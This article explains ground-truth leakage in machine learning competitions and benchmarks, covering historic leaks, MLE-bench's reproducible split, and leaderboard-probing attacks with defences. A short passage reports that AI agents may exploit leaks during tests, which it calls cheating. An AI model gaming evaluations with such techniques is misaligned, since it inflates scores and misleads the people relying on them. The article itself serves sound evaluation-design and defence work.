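# Preventing ground-truth leakage in machine learning competitions and benchmarks

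## How a hidden answer key works and how it fails

In a machine learning competition, teams build systems for the same task, and an organiser ranks them by comparing their output with answers the teams cannot see. A benchmark applies the same principle to a standing set of questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to test new models, often for years. The hidden answers are usually called the ground truth, a term that also covers labels and reference solutions. Leakage is any way a contestant gains information about the ground truth that it would not have in real use, raising its score without improving its skill.

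Practitioners worried about leakage well before language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target that should not be "legitimately available", and cited controversies over public contests in 2010 and 2011. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues call leakage the most important pitfall in evaluating generative AI. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they wrote the paper at Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, and their remedy is more competitions, but they have also spent more than a decade watching contests go wrong.

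### One contest from start to finish

From February to May 2018, sixteen teams from US government laboratories and their affiliates competed to find radioactive material on simulated city streets. In *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019), Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues describe how they designed the event.

The organisers first needed cases with known answers, so they used a simulator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to produce readings like those of a radiation detector on a moving vehicle. Each run took more than 100 settings, including the type of radioactive source, its position and its shielding. Because the organisers chose the settings, they knew what every run contained.

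They then split the runs into a training set and a test set. Competitors received the training set with its answers and built their algorithms on it, then submitted predictions for the test set, whose answers they were not given. A grader, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, turns each submission into a score. In most data competitions, the grader is a fixed formula that the host writes before the contest opens.

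In contests of this kind, the host also splits the test set into two parts and does not disclose the split. The public leaderboard shows each team's best score on one part while the contest runs. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the end and decide the winners. The second part is needed because competitors try many times. The sixteen teams made nearly 1,000 submissions, and each of the top four made between 100 and 250. A team that submits 200 variants and keeps the best has selected partly for luck on the public part, and that luck does not carry over to the private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases the whole test set without labels. A team must therefore predict every case and should not know which ones count toward the final ranking.

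Tests of language models follow the same plan, except that the organiser does not control the training data. The developer trains on whatever text it has collected, and the organiser supplies only the questions and a grader. Agents also complicate grading. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, so the grader often has to check what the agent changed outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

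Organisers also differ in how much they let developers see. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In cross-validation, developers hold both the test cases and the answers, and outsiders must trust them to keep both out of training. In a challenge, developers hold only the test cases, and in a private test they see neither. Users trust the result more as developers see less, but developers trust it less because they cannot examine the data on which their method succeeded or failed.

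### What a score should support

A contest host uses cases with known answers to estimate how a system will do on new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A leaked test can still measure benchmark accuracy without error, since the system did answer those questions correctly, but the leak makes it unreliable to infer generalized accuracy from that score.

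That inference is statistically justified if the test cases are a random draw from the same source as future cases and nothing about the system depends on which cases were drawn. The average score on the test then approximates the average over all cases, with an error that shrinks as the test grows. For 100 questions and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Leakage violates the second condition, and using a bigger test does not correct for that.

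The other condition, that test cases resemble future ones, can fail even without a leak. The Oak Ridge simulator at first covered only one stretch of one street. Anderson-Cook and colleagues wanted methods that would work on any American city street. They noticed that a contest using the simulator's output would have tested only whether a team could find a source on that one street, so the laboratory rebuilt the simulator.

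Sculley and colleagues want a stricter standard for generative AI. A random draw includes test cases that closely resemble training cases. This does little harm for a spam filter, because future spam will resemble old spam too. But people who cite a language model's score on a mathematics exam usually mean that the model can solve problems unlike any in its training data. For that claim, a near-copy of a test question in the training data is a leak, though the classical theory would tolerate it. Whether something counts as leakage therefore depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Finding the answer through a web search invalidates a test of reasoning, but it is the skill being tested in a test of research. Even a leak-free score needs a further argument that the questions measure the property in the claim. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) calls this argument a warrant.

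### The leaked share

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion. Take a system that truly solves 40% of questions of some kind, and give it a test of 100 such questions, of which 25 answers have leaked. It gets those 25 right. Of the other 75 it solves 40%, which is 30. The score is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55,

or 55%, fifteen points above the truth. Write λ for the leaked share, s for the true success rate and S for the score. Then

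S = λ + (1 − λ)s.

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard on average as the rest, that the system uses every leaked answer, and that the leak doesn't help on the other questions. The leak inflates the score by S − s = λ(1 − s), so weak systems gain most. The 25 leaked answers that raise a system from 40% to 55% would raise one at 90% only to 92.5%.

Someone who sees only S cannot work backwards, because there is one equation and two unknowns. All of these combinations produce the same score:

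| Leaked share λ | True success rate s | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 55% | 0% | 55% |

A second measurement with a known leaked share would help distinguish between the rows, whereas more questions with the same leaked share would only make the estimate of S more precise. One such measurement is a test of newly written questions of equal difficulty, where λ is zero. If the system gets 40% there, then λ = (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. This estimate is still rough, because with 100 questions in each test, chance alone gives it a standard error of about nine percentage points.

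The formula for S assumes that the model gets every leaked question right, but a model may have seen a question in training and still get it wrong. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) covers the general case, of which S is a special case. It describes a model's behaviour on a partly leaked benchmark as a mixture, (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁, where α is the share of questions that the model saw in training, P₀ is the distribution of its behaviour on unseen questions, and P₁ is the distribution on seen ones. If P₀ and P₁ are identical, no audit can detect the exposure. If the auditor has no reference for clean behaviour, any behaviour could pass as clean. An audit therefore needs comparable questions as matched controls, some that the model has definitely seen and some that it definitely has not.

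Leakage distorts scores more easily than rankings. If systems A and B have the same leaked share λ, then S_A − S_B = (1 − λ)(s_A − s_B), so the gap between them shrinks but the order stays the same. The order reverses only if the leak favors the weaker system by enough. In the example, the 40% system overtakes a 50% system with no leaked answers once its own leaked share exceeds one sixth.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for such flips among 47 public models. They compared the models' ranking on the original questions of four benchmarks with their ranking on paraphrases, which a model could not have memorised word for word. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect a large unequal leak: on a mathematics benchmark, a model deliberately trained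 on the test questions by its makers fell 17 places. This is fairly good evidence about those 47 models, but they are from the generation of Llama 3 and earlier, and newer ones may differ. A sound ranking also doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a system is above or below a fixed threshold, because that decision requires s itself.

### Faults that resemble leakage

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data. A test on unseen data reveals this because the model scores worse than it did in training. Adaptive overfitting is harder to detect because it comes from repeatedly using one test set to choose between versions of a system. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little adaptive overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy, and the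 exceptions had unusual features, such as a public test set of only 90 cases.

That result is reassuring about overfitting but provides almost no evidence about leakage. If a file's timestamp gives away its label, it does so in both the public and private parts, so both scores rise together and the gap between them stays at zero. The two problems overlap in one case, because, as *The Ladder* (2015) pointed out, a submission can incorporate information about the withheld labels that earlier scores revealed.

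A wrong answer key usually lowers scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Only 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain. After the corrections, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the problem or answer had been wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from graders that reject "4.00" because the key is "4". These faults don't reveal the ground truth to contestants.

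In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up on a popular test of software repair that had both design faults and growing contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Errors in an answer key can expose a leak, because a system that reproduces a peculiar error has probably seen the key.

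Some unexpected solutions are legitimate. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in Anthropic's judgement, served the customer better than the expected solution would have. The airline might disagree, so a benchmark author has to decide whose interests the task represents. For most surprising successes, it is enough to ask whether the method would work on a new case whose answer nobody has yet. Using a real gap in a fare policy would still work there, but copying an answer would not.

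### Who exploits a leak, and by which route

A leak affects scores in the same way whether or not anyone intended it, but the remedy depends heavily on intent. Many leaks are accidental, as when a developer's web crawl collects published test questions or a learning algorithm relies on a stray clue that its team never notices. Cioppa and colleagues distinguish such accidents from deliberate gaming, in which people look for the answers. An AI agent can also exploit a leak itself during the test, without anyone having asked it to. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. The threat of disqualification may deter a team, but it doesn't stop a web crawl from collecting test questions, and there is little reason to expect it to restrain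 an agent whose training rewarded high scores.

Contestants can get information about the ground truth, or bypass it, in six ways. The data may reveal it, for instance through the order of the files. Each leaderboard score reveals a little about it. A language model's training corpus may contain the test questions. The rules may permit outside data or extra attempts that only some contestants can get. The test environment, meaning the machine, files and network connection an agent works with, may contain a finished solution. Finally, the grader may accept work that does not do the task, in which case the contestant does not need the answers.

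## Answers hidden in the data that organisers release

Organisers usually hide the ground truth by deleting the answer column from the test file. Anything they leave in the release, including the other columns, the file names and the order of the rows, can still hold a clue to the answer.

Some clues come from how the organiser assembled the files. Suppose a hospital exports its cancer patients first and its healthy patients afterwards. The row number then predicts cancer, as do patient numbers assigned in export order and the time each scan was saved. Kaggle competitors sometimes call such clues "golden features". Packt's *Handling leakage* explains that a solution built on one can rank high in the contest but be of little or no use to the sponsor.

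Other clues are in the content of the data. *Controlling leaks* describes a classifier that was suspiciously good at telling malignant skin moles from benign ones in photographs. Dermatologists had placed a small ruler beside the moles they thought malignant, and the model relied on the ruler, and therefore on the dermatologists' opinion, which it was supposed to replace.

A test case can also have a close match in the training set. UCSB Library's *Data leakage* gives the example of predicting heart disease from chest X-rays when the same patient appears in both sets. A model can then score well by recognising the patient. Finally, the hidden data may be publicly available elsewhere. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, cites Dato's 2015 Kaggle contest "Truly Native?" as a case where contestants could recover answers through side channels or outside datasets.

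### Which features are legitimate

In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich give one test that covers all these cases. An input feature is legitimate only if it would be available when the model makes its prediction in real use. For example, the number of days an employee missed last month predicts very well whether they were ill that month, but that number isn't known before the illness.

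Two of the three, Rosset and Perlich, had already stated the condition formally with colleagues in *Medical Data Mining* (2009). In their setup, a model predicts an outcome y from inputs x at time t(x), and the outcome becomes known only later, at t(x) + Δt. For each past case i in the data, every value in xᵢ must date from t(xᵢ) or earlier and must not have been changed after that time. If the data meet this condition, the inputs cannot contain the outcome.

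Many databases keep only the current state of their records, which can reflect events that happened after the time of prediction. Rosset and colleagues had this problem at IBM when they tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products and added text from the companies' websites. Only the current versions of the websites were available. Companies that had bought IBM's WebSphere software often mentioned it there, so the word "WebSphere" revealed the purchase that the model was meant to predict. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand but could not rule out subtler traces.

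*Leakage in data mining* proposes a two-step remedy. Whoever collects the data tags each value with the time it became known. The modeller then separates learning from prediction by using only values tagged no later than a case's prediction time as inputs for that case, and by training only on cases that would already have been complete when the model had to predict the test cases. The restriction on training cases is easy to forget, but it is needed because a column can be legitimate for its own row and still give away the answer to another row.

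Perlich gives an example in Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, a podcast interview. Analysts at Amazon wanted to use people's purchases in other categories to predict who would buy jewellery. Their model ranked customers who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Amazon's database contained only people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. With timestamps, the analysts could have avoided this artefact by using purchases to date to predict who would buy jewellery the next month.

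Timing does not always show whether a feature is a leak. Rosset and colleagues point out that a code for a patient's region may be legitimate if cancer really is more common there and doctors will use the model in the same regions. The same code is a leak if patients were given the code because they had cancer.

### Patient numbers and deleted diagnoses

In 2008, Siemens Medical Solutions ran KDD Cup, the oldest data mining competition, on breast cancer detection. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had marked suspicious spots on each patient's X-ray images and described every spot by 117 unexplained numbers. The records also included a patient number.

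Rosset, Perlich and their colleagues won both tasks. Perlich recalls that they found the leak by accident, when they added the patient number to a model and its performance jumped. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report how cancer was distributed over the numbers in the training data:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
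| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the test data. The winners guessed that the records came from different institutions, such as a screening centre and a treatment centre. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

In the first task, contestants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The score was the area under a curve showing the share of cancer patients found, measured between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, so a perfect system would score 0.1. On the team's own held-out data, adding the number range raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. The team won with 0.0933 against the runner-up's 0.089. This lead of 0.0043 is slightly smaller than the 0.0048 gained from the leak, so the leak may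 well have decided first place, although the two figures come from different data and models.

The effect on the second task was much larger. Contestants had to list as many certainly healthy patients as they could, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the patient number, the first cancer patient typically appeared within about 200 names on the lists the team's models produced, compared with around 1,100 when the models used it. The team submitted 1,020 names and attributed its huge lead over the next entry to the leak.

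Siemens could not have fixed this by deleting the patient number. Perlich and colleagues took only the benign spots, so that signs of cancer could not affect the result, and tried to predict from the 117 image measurements which range a patient's number fell in. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. The images themselves revealed their source, perhaps because the machines had different settings. Any reasonable model could have used this information without its makers knowing, and Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the reported scores were probably too high.

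The same team won another contest that year, run by the data mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Contestants had to find hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records but left everything else in place. Some records therefore had a flag for a medical condition but no condition listed, and in the test data every one of these was a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84. The runner-up scored 0.83, so a model that used only this leak would have beaten every team except the winners, who scored 0.88.

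Teams could also easily exploit this leak by mistake. The winners had coded it as an explicit feature, but their automatic feature-building software also reached 0.88 without that feature. In another experiment, they entered the number of diagnosis codes into a model as an ordinary quantity, and it scored 0.80. When they entered each count as a separate category, it scored 0.88, because the model could now give "no codes" its own weight. A team that made this change for ordinary technical reasons would have seen its score improve and had no particular reason to ask why.

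### Prices from the future

In 2010 INFORMS ran a contest to predict stock price movements over the next 60 minutes, at five-minute intervals (KDnuggets, *INFORMS stock prediction contest*, 2010). The organisers hoped the methods would help high-frequency traders. The data had 609 explanatory variables, including stock prices, sector figures and market indexes.

The answer for 9:30 depends on the price at 10:30. In a table with five-minute steps, the 10:30 row comes twelve rows later and shows what the rest of the market was doing then. Each row is safe to use for its own prediction, but the full table also gives contestants later data that the prediction should not use. Contestants found this by studying the lags between price series. IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), a blog post by a contestant who had finished far down the rankings,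 reported that most of the top finishers had used future information to find the right lag.

The organisers responded with two rankings, both listed in KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010). Cole Harris, Christopher Hefele and Nan Zhou led the overall ranking of 147 solutions. Three other teams led the ranking for entries "not using future information", so the leak determined the entire top three. Harris, Hefele and Zhou still presented their methods at the society's annual meeting, although the methods needed prices from an hour ahead, which traders don't have.

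A sceptical organiser could have suspected a problem from the scores alone. Perlich's rule of thumb for a stock market contest is that an AUC above 0.55 means something has gone wrong.

### Rebuilding the hidden part from public sources

Removing names and numbers does not help much if contestants can find the original data. In the Social Network Challenge, which Kaggle ran for the IJCNN 2011 conference, 119 teams tried to predict missing links in a network of 1.1 million users. The organisers had downloaded the network from a real site, replaced every user's identity with a random number and held back some of the links. The test set contained 4,480 real links and as many fake ones.

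During the contest, it came out on the forum that the site was Flickr, a photo-sharing service. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they then downloaded a large part of Flickr themselves and matched it to the contest's network. They started from the most popular users, because a user whom very many others link to in one copy is likely to be among the most linked-to in the other. For each pair of popular users, they measured how much their sets of followers overlapped, using the cosine similarity

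|X ∩ Y| / √(|X| · |Y|),

which is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. They compared the pattern of overlaps in the two networks by eye and identified ten users.

Starting from those ten, the program repeatedly took an unidentified contest user and looked for the Flickr account whose already-identified neighbours were most similar. If each had six such neighbours and five were the same people, the similarity was 5/√(6 · 6), or 0.83. The program accepted a match if the similarity was at least 0.5, at least four neighbours matched, and the best candidate led the next by at least 0.2. Each match made further matches possible. After a few hours on a laptop, the program had identified about 120,000 users, 99.3% of them correctly. After a second pass with looser criteria, it had identified about 80% of the users in the test set. A link can be checked only if both of its users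 are identified, so this covered about 0.8², or 64%, of the test links, close to the 64.7% the team reports.

For the final entry, the team looked up 57% of the test links directly. For another 19%, it had several candidate accounts per user, but all the candidates gave the same answer. It needed machine learning only for the remaining 24%. The entry won with an AUC of 0.981. Cukierski, Yang and Hamner came second with 0.969, using link prediction alone. The winners' learning model scored 0.953 on the whole test set, even though they had trained it on some of the recovered answers. They would probably not have won without the lookup.

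Narayanan and colleagues meant the entry as a warning. Once they had a clear lead, they told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw, but the organisers let the entry stand. The researchers also thought that a less open team could escape detection. The Netflix Prize had required potential winners to hand over their code and a description of their algorithm. This would expose a program that simply looked up answers, but probably not a team that trained an ordinary model on recovered test answers to close a small gap, because winning models combine many algorithms and can hide a lot of memorised data. A winning team in Kaggle's PetFinder contest later hid recovered answers in its entry.

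Getting the answers took far less effort in a recent case, MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on 75 old Kaggle contests. Kaggle keeps its test answers secret, so the benchmark's builders made new test sets by splitting off part of the public training data. They used a fixed random seed, the number from which a computer generates a random-looking sequence. The same seed and the same file always produce the same split, so anyone with the public data could repeat the split and read off the answers. This gave a perfect score in 74 of the 75 contests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten agent benchmarks, lists answers within the agent's reach as one of MLE-bench's two major flaws.

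A secret seed would have made this exploit harder but would not have removed the leak. Every question in such a test set is still on Kaggle's website with its answer, and a contestant could look up the answers by matching the questions' content. To remove the leak, the builders would need to use cases whose answers nobody has published or block the contestant's access to the public copy.

### How much each kind of leak adds

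The contests that people still write about had spectacular leaks. Two studies from 2026 deliberately introduced more ordinary leaks to measure them.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 collections of tabular data, each with a yes-or-no outcome and a median of about 1,900 rows. For each one he ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same splits with the same random seed, so that the only difference between them was the leak. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 comparisons of the same kind, from eight datasets, five leaks, three types of model and five splits. The table gives the average gain in AUC, where one point is 0.01:

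| Fault | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using all rows, test rows included | under 0.5 | −0.01 |
| Choosing features with the help of test labels | 1.8 with very many features, otherwise negligible | 1.9 |
| Copies of rows | over 7 at the extreme | 1.5 |
| Replacing a category by its average outcome, test labels included | – | 2.4 |
| Random split where the data change over time | 2.3 | – |

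Rescaling, the leak textbooks warn about most, has little effect in either study. It uses the inputs of the test rows but not their answers. Leaks that involve the answers, or entire test rows, have a much larger effect. Sharma's figure for copies comes from adding 20% of the test rows to the training set and has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.8 points. The intervals are wide because he treats the eight datasets, rather than the 600 runs, as independent evidence.

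The damage also depends on the model. In Sharma's study, copied rows raised the score of a random forest, which can memorise single cases, by 2.55 points, but raised that of logistic regression by only 0.65. Roth finds the same tendency across six algorithms. With 10% of rows duplicated, the mean gain divided by its standard deviation across datasets was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple method, and 1.11 for decision trees. A leak that looks harmless when the organiser tests it on a simple baseline may therefore raise a stronger contestant's score substantially.

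Replacing a category with the average outcome of its members can leak a row's answer into its inputs, because the average includes that row's own outcome. Sharma tested this by assigning rows to random categories unrelated to the outcome. With two rows per category, the test row's own answer made up about half of the average, and the leak added 5.9 points. With fifty rows per category, it added 0.6 points.

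Roth's figure for time is the least certain. It comes from only 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and the effect was close to zero where the data changed little over time. A random split also hides the leakage, because it mixes later rows into the training data of every fold and leaves no score free of it for comparison.

These averages probably understate the risk in a contest. Several of Sharma's datasets were so easy that the AUC without leakage was above 0.98, which left little to gain. Both studies also examined mistakes in handling data, whereas contestants actively search for leaks, and the leak in the pneumonia contest alone was enough for an AUC of 0.84. Even the averages are large enough to decide a contest like the Social Network Challenge, where the winners led by 1.2 points.

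### Checks before launch

An organiser can find most of these leaks before contestants do, starting with a check of each column. Guts recommends describing every column in writing and asking, "Will I have this feature at prediction time in my workflow?" If nobody knows when a column's values were entered into the database, the organiser should find out or leave the column out.

Organisers should split the data before any other processing. All records of one patient, customer or device should go on the same side of the split, and if the task is to predict the future, the test cases should be later than the training cases. Random splitting fails badly because it can put related records on both sides. If each patient has four images and a quarter of all images go into the test set at random, a given test image has a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of having at least one other image of the same patient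 in the training set.

A search for duplicates has to cover exact copies and near-copies, such as a cropped photograph or a record with one corrected field. It should also include public sources, since a copy that reveals the answer may be on someone else's website.

Organisers should replace identifiers with fresh random numbers. Rosset and colleagues warn that anonymisation can itself create a leak, for example when a hospital replaces social security numbers with system-generated numbers that reflect when and where it registered the patient. Organisers should also shuffle the rows and save all the files again in one format, so that file names, sizes and dates no longer differ between classes. If they remove part of a record because it contains the answer, they should remove similar parts from the other records too, because otherwise the gap reveals the answer, as it did in the pneumonia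 example.

After this cleaning, the organiser can try to win the contest by illegitimate means, such as training a model on only row numbers, identifiers, file sizes, dates and counts of missing values. That model should do no better than chance. KDD Cup 2008 would have failed this test. Going by the published counts for the training patients, the four ranges of patient numbers alone give an AUC of about 0.95. If the data come from several sources, the organiser can also repeat the winners' experiment and try to predict the source from the healthy cases. If this works, the source is visible in the data, and the organiser has to balance the share of positive cases across sources or use only one source.

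A trial with ordinary models is useful too, provided the organiser writes down beforehand what a good score would be. Rosset and colleagues advise investigating any model that does much better or much worse than expected, and any small technical change that produces a large gain.

None of these checks protects a test set drawn from public data. Narayanan and colleagues considered several ways to release a social network so that nobody could match it to its source, and found none that was both safe and convenient. The most rigorous, differential privacy, adds calibrated noise to what the organiser releases, but it limits which learning methods contestants can use. An organiser whose source data is public has to either collect new data or keep both the test cases and the answers private and run the contestants' programs on them.

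## Reading hidden answers off the leaderboard

Even if a host has removed every clue from the data, each leaderboard score reveals something about the ground truth. Leaderboard probing means submitting repeatedly and using the scores to learn about the hidden answers.

The simplest probe is a constant prediction. Suppose a contest has 12,000 test cases, each labeled 0 or 1, and reports accuracy on a public part of 4,000 cases. A contestant who predicts 1 for every case and scores 0.31 knows that 1,240 of the public labels are 1. The contestant can then change one prediction to 0. If the score rises by 1/4,000, that label is 0, and if it falls by the same amount, the label is 1. If the score stays the same, the case belongs to the private part. Revealing every public label this way could take one submission per test case, or more than six years at five submissions a day.

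Changing many predictions at once is faster. An accuracy score on 4,000 labels has 4,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 4,001, or about 12, bits of information. The labels can hold up to 4,000 bits, so a contestant would need at least 334 accuracy scores to be sure of recovering all of them. Climbing the leaderboard takes much less information than recovering every label.

### Random guesses and a majority vote

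In 2015 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt described an attack that needs neither the data nor a model. This version has one small improvement:

1. Submit k random vectors, each with a 0 or 1 for every test case.
2. Keep every vector that scores above one half. Invert the others, swapping each 0 and 1, so that they would score above one half too.
3. For each case, predict the label that the majority of the k vectors give.

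With n public labels, the accuracy of a random vector has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 percentage points for n = 4,000. After step 2, every vector is on the lucky side of one half. A normally distributed number is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Each vector therefore gets a given public label right with probability

1/2 + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 0.4/√n,

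or about 50.6%.

The majority vote turns many slight advantages into a larger one. For any one label, the expected number of correct votes is k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if this number exceeds k/2. The expected number is above that mark by 0.4k/√n, which is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations. The public accuracy of the final vector is therefore about

Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

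where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. For k = 700 and n = 4,000, this is Φ(0.33), or 63%. On the private part, the vector is right 50% of the time, because none of the scores depended on those labels.

Hardt discarded the low-scoring vectors instead of inverting them, which leaves about 350 votes and gives a score of 59%. Either version is much better than testing one case at a time. If a third of the 12,000 test cases are public, 700 single-case probes would reveal about 233 public labels and raise the score to only 53%. The random vectors are more efficient because each one tests all the public labels at once, and the contestant doesn't need to know which cases are public.

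A contestant could run something like this attack by accident, since data scientists routinely average the models that scored best.

Hardt also tried a more general version on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest about hospital stays with a $3 million prize pool. The answers there were numbers rather than yes or no, so he took two existing solutions and, for each patient, randomly picked the prediction of one or the other. He kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two solutions and combined them by majority vote. Within 700 submissions, the error fell from 0.462 to 0.452, which would have moved an entry from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. The contest was over, so this was a simulation in which Hardt modeled the hidden answers from published information. The number of submissions was realistic, though, since one team in the real contest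 had made 671.

### Metrics that reveal more per submission

Accuracy only counts correct answers. Many contests instead use log-loss, which requires contestants to submit a probability for each possible label. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better. Contestants choose the probabilities, so they control how much each possible label would add to the score if it were correct.

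Suppose three cases each have a label of 0 or 1, and a contestant submits 0.269, 0.119 and 0.018 as the probabilities that the labels are 1. If all three labels are 0, the total log loss is 0.458. A label of 1 adds 1 to that total for the first case, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. A total of 5.458 therefore means that the first and third labels are 1 and the second is 0. Each of the eight possible combinations gives a different total, so one submission reveals all three labels.

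*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) reports using this method in a real contest on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes, and Kaggle reported the log-loss on all of them, up to five times a day. Whitehill tested six images at a time. He assigned a probability of 1/3 per class to every image he had not yet reached, so that he could calculate their share of the loss and subtract it. A program then checked which of the 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings of the six images matched the remaining loss. He could not find suitable probabilities for seven images, because the number of labellings triples with each extra image and contest software does not accept probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

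After fewer than 100 submissions, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a perfect log-loss of 0.00000. He ranked fourth of 848, tied with several others, without ever downloading the images. In the second stage, Kaggle added new images, so the original 512 made up a quarter of the test set. He submitted a probability of 1/3 for each class on the new images and finished 225th. He placed ahead of about 600 others without a model because the final ranking also counted the 512 images whose labels had leaked.

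The precision of the reported score matters a great deal. Whitehill simulated a contest with 2,048 cases in three classes, in which the leaderboard used a fixed but unknown quarter of them. He tested four cases per submission and rounded the scores to different numbers of decimals:

| Decimals reported | Public labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
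| 5 | 93.6% |

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single carefully built submission can reveal every label, whatever the number of classes, if the leaderboard reports scores with unlimited precision. Real leaderboards don't report enough digits for that, since giving each possible labelling of 512 yes-or-no cases its own score would take about 154 digits. But the paper also gives attacks that work with limited precision and with noise added to the scores.

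The area under the curve (AUC) is harder to exploit because it depends only on how a submission orders the cases, and a constant prediction always gets 0.5. But Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, found that an AUC score can sometimes reveal labels with certainty. In one example, a contestant gives four cases the probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and gets an AUC of 0.75. The only labels that produce this score are 1, 0, 1 and 0, in that order.

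In a larger example, the contestant knows that there are 45 negative and 55 positive cases. These form 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs of one negative and one positive case, so an AUC of 0.985 means that the submission put 37 pairs (1.5%) in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked cases were positive, it would form wrong pairs with at least 38 negative cases ranked above it, so all seven must be negative. By the same argument, the 17 highest-ranked cases must be positive.

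This attack requires a model that is already very good, and it reveals only the labels the model was surest about. Whitehill also showed that the number of labellings consistent with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test set, so trying them all works only for tiny test sets. Small gains can still matter, as in KDD Cup 2015, where the top two entries were 0.0003 apart.

### Defences and their costs

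The most reliable defence is the private part of the test set, because no score reported during the contest depends on its labels. Hardt's 63% would not carry over to the private part. Splitting the test set does give honest contestants noisier feedback. For a system with 80% accuracy, a public score on 4,000 of 12,000 cases has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the host used them all. The final ranking is also noisier than it would be on the full set.

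Private scores have to stay hidden during a contest, because anyone who can see them can use every attack in this section on the labels that decide the prize. In December 2020, users noticed that Kaggle's website was sending their browsers the private scores and ranks of their own entries while contests were still running. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, Kaggle found that the bug might have been live since November 18, 2019. It identified one person who it believed had used the bug to gain an advantage, and expected the results of most closed contests to stand.

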